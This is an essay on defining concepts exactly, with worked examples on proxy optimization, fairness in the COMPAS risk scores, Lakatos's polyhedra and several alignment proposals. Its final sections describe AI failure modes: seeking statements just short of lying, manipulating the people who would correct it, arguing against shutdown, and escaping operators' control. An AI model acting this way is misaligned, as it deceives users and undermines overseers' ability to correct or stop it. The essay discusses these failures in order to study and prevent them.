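Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a planner who values happiness plus beauty but can measure only happiness. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty. If both start at 3, the planner can raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. If the planner keeps going, happiness ends at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25. But if both start at 2, the same policy raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Whether optimizing a proxy does harm overall depends on the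 starting point and on how far the neglected value can fall.

Neth can calculate where the policy starts to do harm because the example includes the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate this point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimize. The premise is plausible for goals that nobody can write down, but it doesn't apply to every formal requirement, because people can sometimes prove that a requirement gives them what they want.

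Zero mutual information between a secret and what an attacker sees is such a requirement. Engineers can prove that a design meets it. A one-time pad, for example, combines each message with a new string of bits, and the result has no mutual information with the message as long as the bits are random and secret. A reader objected that nobody can confirm the requirement by measurement, since two unrelated coins may both land heads, heads, tails and look perfectly dependent, but the proof doesn't rely on measurement.

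Designs with mutual information close to zero need more care. Mutual information is an average, so it is tiny even for a device that reveals its entire key once in a million transmissions, much as publishing one random person's record looks almost harmless on average. The argument about ε doesn't rule out such leaks.

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, objected to defining True Names by their robustness. He thought robustness follows from having the right concept but doesn't explain what makes the concept right. Similarly, "it is hard to push" describes an effect of inertia without saying what inertia is. Wentworth largely agreed. A ban on publishing any data, for example, would hold up against every attacker who studies published data, but it isn't what people mean by privacy. So although failure under pressure shows that a definition is wrong for its purpose, a definition can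 survive pressure and still capture the wrong concept. Wentworth's own "acid test" is therefore broader, requiring both mathematical and empirical proof that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

### Fairness in risk scores

Sometimes the informal requirements conflict, and no formula meets them all. Courts in the United States have used a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts a dispute over the program that began in 2016. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups.

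Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why such complaints are hard to satisfy together. Three rates matter here. Precision is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program does not label high risk. The false-positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who don't reoffend. If p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend, then

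false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 50 and 20 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend but have a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
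| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a harmless person in group B. No program can remove this gap while keeping the other two rates equal, unless it never labels a harmless person high-risk. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

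When base rates are closer, false-positive rates differ less. With base rates of 50 and 48 percent, the false-positive rates would be 20 and 18.5 percent. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites research that found that many models are approximately fair by several conflicting measures at once, and argues that developers can accept the inconsistency. That is good advice where base rates are close, but it doesn't help with the groups in the table.

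One response is that some of the requirements are bad definitions of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against requiring equal false-positive rates. A court could meet that requirement in the table's case by labelling another 120 harmless people in group B as high risk, which would harm them without helping anyone in group A.

One difficulty with calibration is that it depends on which group is considered. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) connects this with the old problem of choosing a reference class. Suppose 100 people have a score of 30 percent and 30 of them reoffend. If 50 are under 25, and 20 of those reoffend but only 10 of the 50 older people do, the rates are 40 and 20 percent. The score is then calibrated for the whole group but not for either half.

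The other response is that "fairness" covers several concepts, each with its own legitimate definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches criteria to uses. For a medical screening test that leads to a second look, equal miss rates may matter most. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. A doctor needs a clinical score to be calibrated to make sense of it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) quotes the researcher Reuben Binns, who calls "fairness" in machine learning a "placeholder term" for various egalitarian considerations.

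The second response explains the dispute better. People who understand the arithmetic still disagree about which rate matters, and their answer usually depends on whose position they are considering. Wentworth holds that if two formulas with different results seem equally plausible, at least one of them is wrong. Here each formula may be right about a different concept, so calling any one of them "fairness" would be premature. A court can still sensibly require equal false-positive rates for detention if it also forbids achieving them by detaining more harmless people.

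Matsui Smola and Smola go further, proving that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion in their model compares the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups differ at all, there is another quantity whose averages differ. The proof resembles Ville's theorem, which showed that no list of selection rules guarantees every property of a random sequence. But their model counts any difference between groups as potential unfairness, even a difference in height that no decision depends on. The theorem therefore shows that a checklist can't detect every difference, but not which differences are unfair.

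In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that fairness is a property of algorithms, because an algorithm's statistics are only vaguely related to what happens to people. On this view, judging fairness requires examining the organization that uses the algorithm's score. Definitions of privacy changed in a similar way when researchers began judging the procedure that produced a published table instead of the table itself.

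### Scoring the cases

The next table applies the six questions to ten definitions that failed or ran into serious trouble and to four that succeeded. The answers use only what people could have known within about five years of each definition's proposal. An asterisk marks an answer based on a short argument anyone could have made at the time, rather than on an objection known to date from those years. A dash means there was no clear evidence either way.

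| Definition | Single formula | Search for failure | Unlike uses | Redescription | Independent routes | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer's first criterion of meaning, 1936 | fail | fail | fail | pass* | fail | fail* | premature in part |
| Carnap's c*, 1945 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | – | premature in part |
| Intelligence as a symbol system, 1975 | fail* | fail* | fail | fail* | pass | – | premature in part |
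| Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, 2007 | fail | fail* | – | fail* | – | fail* | no fixed ranking |
| Common sense as deduction, 1958 | fail* | fail | – | – | – | – | premature |
| Persistence by minimization, about 1980 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | – | wrong |
| Von Mises's collectives, 1919 | fail | fail | – | – | – | – | premature |
| Church's random sequences, 1940 | fail | fail | fail | pass* | fail | fail* | wrong |
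| k-anonymity as privacy, 2002 | fail | fail | fail | pass* | fail | fail | wrong |
| Utility indifference, 2010 | fail | fail | fail | pass* | – | fail | wrong |
| Computability, 1936 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | – | success |
| Shannon's entropy, 1948 | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | success |
| Martin-Löf's random sequences, 1966 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | success |
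| Differential privacy, 2006 | fail | pass | pass | pass* | pass | pass | success |

Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Question | Failures caught (of 10) | Failures missed | No evidence | False alarms (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single formula | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Search for failure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlike uses | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Redescription | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent routes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
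| Pressure | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Almost no definition is the only possible formula for its concept, and this is true of two of the successes. Schnorr proposed alternatives to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, and the idea of privacy doesn't determine how large ε should be in differential privacy. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence against a definition, though users can learn from it which choices they still have to defend.

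Testing a definition by redescription misses half of the failures. Ayer's criterion passes because it counts every statement as meaningful in every language. Agreement between independent routes can also mislead. With one predicate, c* agrees with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, but this did not improve its treatment of laws. McCarthy, Reiter and McDermott built their logics in different ways, but all of the logics left open whether Fred survives the shooting, because they contained the same mistake. For symbol systems, the independent routes led to the general-purpose computer, which is a different concept from intelligence.

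The search for failure looks perfect partly because most of these definitions are famous for a striking counterexample that someone found. The table omits definitions that people quietly abandoned or that are wrong in ways nobody has noticed. The controls are also few and well known, and if one more had produced an absurd verdict, the rate of false alarms would have doubled. Searching for failure overlaps with pressure, too, since a critic looking for counterexamples does much the same work as an attacker.

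Hindsight also affects the grades. Nine of the 38 failures that the questions caught have an asterisk, because an argument that looks short today may have been hard to find before anyone knew where to look. Without those nine, pressure catches two failures instead of five, and redescription catches only one. The grades also depend on what the definition is for. K-anonymity would pass the search for failure if it had to protect only people's identities in a single table, and differential privacy would fail if it had to cover everything people mean by privacy.

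The questions are also better at finding wrong definitions than premature ones. k-anonymity and Church's definition fail more of them than von Mises's collectives do, because they were exact enough to test. The two definitions whose outcome is simply "premature" have four dashes each in the table. McCarthy did not say how wide a range of consequences was wide enough, and von Mises did not say which rules were admissible, so critics had little to test. A question that nobody can answer may be a better sign of prematurity than a clear failure. The table can't test the other sign, disagreement about whether a counterexample counts, because the verdicts in its last column already rely on it.

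A fairer trial would grade new definitions before anyone knows how they turn out. For example, Thornley's POST lets an agent have preferences only between runs of the same length, and one can already ask whether "length" means minutes or moves. If a faster computer lets an agent make 200 moves in an hour instead of 100, POST permits a preference between the two runs only if length means minutes. Researchers could grade POST and MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness now, then compare the grades with the outcomes in five years.

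## Whether to formalize early, wait, or do without a definition

Researchers can evaluate Thornley's POST only because Thornley defined it exactly. Anyone with a less settled idea first has to decide whether and when to define it. They can write an exact definition early and let critics attack it, or keep the idea informal until it becomes clearer. Machine learning now also lets them train a system on examples of the concept without ever defining it.

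### Formalizing early

In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell claimed that nobody can measure temperature "fundamentally", meaning on a scale built from simple comparisons without measuring anything else first. He thought such a scale needed a physical process of addition, like laying two rods end to end to add their lengths. Temperature lacks one, because combining two jars of gas at the same temperature does not make gas that is twice as hot. Gustav Bergmann and Kenneth Spence applied the same view to psychology in 1944.

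The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that a little mathematics would have stopped them. *The Desirability of Formalization in Science* (Suppes 1968) explains that a scale can rest on equal differences instead of sums. Suppose four objects have temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C, which are 50, 68, 86 and 104 °F. On both scales, the first two differ by as much as the last two. But the first two add up to the third only in Celsius, since 50 + 68 is 118, not 86, so equal differences do not depend on addition. If people can judge which differences are equal, and their judgments obey certain axioms, the judgments determine a scale except for its unit and zero point. Suppes argued that people in a field with exact definitions do not call something impossible without proving it.

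Suppes's example of a successful formalization is the set of axioms for probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Before then, people were confused about elementary matters, such as which things have a probability at all. People accepted the axioms almost at once, but Suppes admitted that some things nobody would call probabilities also satisfy them. For instance, each province's share of a country's land satisfies them. The axioms state rules that people already agreed on and leave open what a probability is, so someone who means a long-run frequency and someone who means a degree of belief can both use them.

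Counterexamples can also improve a definition, as Lakatos (1963) shows in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*. In this dialogue, a class discusses a formula that Leonhard Euler discovered in 1750. For any polyhedron, which is roughly a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is supposed to be 2. The formula holds for a cube, but the students find shapes for which it fails:

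| Shape | Corners | Edges | Faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Star with twelve five-pointed faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

One student calls the hollow cube a "monster" and redefines a polyhedron as a surface, so that the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra. Another student then offers two joined tetrahedra as a counterexample. The first replies with a stricter definition, requiring exactly two faces to meet at every edge, but the picture frame satisfies that too. Someone sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. The class does learn from these failures what the formula depends on. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*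 (2009) notes that the polyhedra that obey the formula turned out to be worth distinguishing. They are, roughly, the ones whose surface could be stretched into a sphere.

The real history was slower. An exact definition lets people recognize a counterexample, but someone still has to think of it. Euler's own definition covered the hollow cube, yet Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample only in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. Kepler had described the star in 1619, 131 years before Euler found the formula. It is a counterexample only if a five-pointed star counts as a polygon, and mathematicians disagreed about that.

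Several ideas from earlier sections have both an informal and an exact version:

| Informal idea | Exact version | Time until a serious objection |
|---|---|---|
| Experience must be able to test factual claims | Ayer's second definition, 1946 | 3 years |
| No gambling system beats a random series | Church's definition, 1940 | none, since Ville's theorem was a year older |
| Things normally stay as they are | Persistence by minimization, about 1980 | about 6 years |
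| Published data should not expose anyone | k-anonymity, 2002 | under 5 years |
| Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments | Legg and Hutter's score, 2007 | 8 years |

The informal ideas all still have supporters. The contrast with the exact definitions is partly due to the choice of cases, because the table leaves out exact definitions that succeeded. The critics also didn't necessarily refute the ideas themselves. Martin-Löf's later definition, for example, preserves the idea that no gambling system works.

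Vague claims can also survive for no good reason. Bergmann and Spence repeated Campbell's mistake 24 years later. In 1958, McCarthy defined common sense as deduction, and when McDermott gave up that view 29 years later, the two sides still did not agree on what would settle the question.

### Waiting until an idea settles

The mathematician Jacob Schwartz warned in a 1962 essay that exactness can also protect a bad idea. Glasner (2019) quotes the essay at length in *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind*. For example, a physicist knows that the standard equation for the hydrogen atom is an approximation that leaves out several effects, and does not take its details too seriously. A mathematician who has worked hard to solve the equation may be shocked to learn this. Schwartz also wrote that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad", meaning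 that mathematicians can derive theorems from any assumption, however silly, and the theorems make people take it seriously.

Schwartz added that applying a theory makes people overlook whatever its formulas leave out. For example, the researchers who patched k-anonymity still looked only at the published table, not at the procedure that produced it. One of Glasner's readers objected that the fault lies with people who forget their assumptions, not with mathematics. That is true, but Schwartz's point was that mathematics makes the assumptions easier to forget.

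Gian-Carlo Rota, another mathematician, thought that philosophers had copied the wrong part of mathematics, its exact definitions. Words such as "mind" and "memory" have no exact meaning, but people use them successfully. In *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics upon Philosophy*, Rota (1991) predicted that philosophers who insist on exact definitions will call a problem meaningless when it doesn't fit them. The Vienna Circle treated metaphysics in much this way.

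According to Rota, "mathematics starts with a definition, philosophy ends with a definition". But he thought this order is partly an illusion even in mathematics, because mathematicians choose definitions to prove the theorems they already want, then present the definitions first as if they had picked them freely. Someone who imitates a finished textbook therefore skips the work that made its definitions good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos similarly thought that mathematical concepts begin vague or ambiguous and become sharper through a long debate about proofs and counterexamples. So Lakatos supports stating a conjecture early, but not treating its first definitions as final.

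Suppes and Rota disagreed about whether formal logic had helped philosophy. Suppes thought philosophers had made more visible progress on the foundations of mathematics than on anything else, and he credited formalization. Rota thought logic had succeeded only by giving up its philosophical questions and becoming another branch of mathematics. The definition of computability counts against Rota's view. Before anyone had defined computability exactly, mathematicians had asked whether a mechanical method could decide which statements follow from given axioms. Church and Turing answered this question by using an exact definition to prove that no such method exists in general.

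Garrabrant waits to formalize. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* reports that he keeps his ideas and problems vague until they settle into a final formal shape. One result was finite factored sets, a mathematical theory of time and causality that he discusses in Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). In the comments on his *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Shimi argued that this theory exposes gaps or unwarranted assumptions in Judea Pearl's earlier account of causality, which other researchers had cited as a model of turning philosophy into mathematics. If Shimi is right, even a very successful formalization can need more work.

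Waiting in this sense still involves work. Shimi recommends listing what the concept does and does not cover, and trying to explain it without mathematics. Shimi also suggests building several simple formal models that contradict each other, so that nobody can settle on one without further thought. Finally, Shimi warns that people trained in mathematics may choose a definition for its elegance when a messier one would be more accurate.

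Shimi thinks this advice would harm philosophy and the social sciences other than economics. People in those fields already distrust formalization, and Shimi advises them to build more mathematical models. A philosopher who has discussed "manipulation" for ten years without an example that could prove anyone wrong has little to gain from waiting longer.

*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* makes a different case for early mathematics, arguing that AI safety needs better concepts and that mathematics can help people invent them. If so, someone who avoids all mathematics until the concept is clear may never get a clear concept. Shimi's contradictory models suggest that people can avoid this problem by writing exact definitions early without adopting any of them. This would limit the harm, because a definition does most harm when other people start to build on it.

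### Learning the concept from examples

AI developers have not waited for an exact definition of honesty or helpfulness. They train a model on a vast amount of human writing, then reward it for answers that people or other models judge good.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, sees some promise in this approach in a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Human writing is full of words like "honest", so a model has to learn what they mean early in its training. Evolution, by contrast, could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith admits that a model may understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the model wants.

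The learned concept may still differ slightly from the human one. Carlsmith calls an AI's version of honesty "schmonesty" and argues that it can be good enough if it gives safe results in the cases that actually arise. How good it must be depends on how the AI uses it. Suppose a model's concept of honesty gives one answer in 1,000 far too high a score. If the model writes an answer for other reasons and then checks whether it is honest, it will be misled at most about once in 1,000 answers. If it writes a million answers and picks the one with the highest score, about a thousand of them will be overrated, and it will probably pick one of those.

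Carlsmith therefore rejects the older idea that every concept in an AI's goals must survive unlimited optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not even build a machine that maximizes paperclips as they understand them, because the machine would end up making borderline objects that only it counts as paperclips. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization a particular AI will apply to it. But he concedes that an AI that merely avoids lying may still look for the most useful statement that falls just short of a lie. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues, more pessimistically, that an optimizing AI will search for such borderline cases.

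Training on examples does not settle cases that people have not settled. Carlsmith asks whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral ideas to this question. People who agree about familiar cases may extend them differently, and no experiment will show who is right. A trained model can still give a fluent answer, and its users may not notice that the answer depends on a moral choice they did not make.

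A learned concept is also harder to criticize than a formula. Church could refute Ayer's definition with a short argument because he could see all of it. To criticize a concept learned by a trained model, people have to test cases one by one or study the network's internal workings, which they only partly understand.

### A goal written entirely in mathematics

The research group Orthogonal wants an AI's goal to consist entirely of mathematics, without learned concepts, because "ontologies break and reshape as the AI learns and changes" (*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*). An ontology here is the set of basic things an AI uses to describe the world. For example, an AI might learn to respect its operators' wishes, and later come to describe people as patterns of activity in brain cells. Nothing in the new description might clearly correspond to a wish. A mathematical goal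 would keep its meaning through such changes.

It is hard to judge how often such breaks would occur. People keep most of their goals when their picture of the world changes. Learning quantum mechanics, for example, doesn't change what a student wants for dinner. But someone who stops believing in God may give up goals that shaped their whole life. The danger seems greatest when a goal refers to something the new picture leaves out.

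A mathematical goal must also refer to the real world somewhere. Orthogonal's proposal for this is QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). Roughly, the goal identifies a question that a person received and the answer they gave, then uses the answers they would have given to other questions to determine what the AI should do. Leake and Persson wrote this out as mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

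QACI does not define what is good, or even what a "diamond" is, a common example of a simple goal. In a discussion of *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a defender of the plan says that specifying diamonds in a way that survives changes in physics is harder than solving alignment. Data connected with a person are easier to specify.

Orthogonal and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to, because both leave the content of human values to human judgment. Orthogonal wants an exact formula for whose judgment counts and how to find it. That may be easier to define than "good", but an error in the formula could be very serious. The formula might pick out the wrong data, or the person whose judgment it uses might give bad answers to questions far outside their experience. An AI built to keep the same goal through every later improvement would keep the error too.

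### When a mistake can't be undone

Ayer conceded in a second edition that his first criterion had failed, and Shimi rewrote a blog post. Neither mistake did much harm, so in research it makes sense to try many definitions. If ten people each propose one, and each proposal independently has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and critics can discard the wrong ones. But if a powerful system adopts one of the ten before anyone has tested it, and nobody can change it afterwards, the system has a 90 percent chance of pursuing the wrong thing.

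Privacy is an intermediate case. Researchers can replace k-anonymity with a better definition, but a hospital cannot recall records that people have already copied. Someone publishing medical data therefore needs stronger evidence for a privacy definition than someone publishing a paper about that definition.

Carlsmith points out that most mistakes about concepts are not disasters. For example, people get along despite disagreeing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether a remark was dishonest. An AI that is unsure can often ask. The worst behaviour, such as killing people or escaping from its operators' control, is easy to recognize as unwanted without a subtle definition. Carlsmith wants developers to aim first for AIs that follow instructions and avoid such behaviour, and then use these AIs to help with the harder concepts. But Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely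 on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

Manipulation is a difficult exception to this plan. Operators may notice and correct an AI's wrong concept of honesty, but an AI with a wrong concept of manipulation may influence the people who would have to correct it. Researchers would face this risk while using advanced AIs to study the problem, so they cannot wait for those AIs to help solve it. Yet if Byrnes is right that the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will, an exact definition of manipulation as a whole would be premature, and examples of it would teach an AI the same confusion.

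Waiting has drawbacks too, because developers keep releasing AI systems in the meantime. In 2021 Shimi wrote that many researchers had given up hope of formalizing everything that alignment might require, partly because there would not be enough time if powerful AI came soon. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that his organization still valued its work on formal foundations, but had moved part of its effort elsewhere for the same reason.

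Developers could combine a learned concept of manipulation with exact tests for particular kinds of it, such as checking whether an AI's arguments change with its operators' reasons for shutting it down. Failing a test would be a reason to stop using the AI, but passing would be weaker evidence, since the AI might manipulate people in ways the test does not cover. Developers would therefore still need a way to switch it off that does not depend on the judgment of people who talk to it every day.
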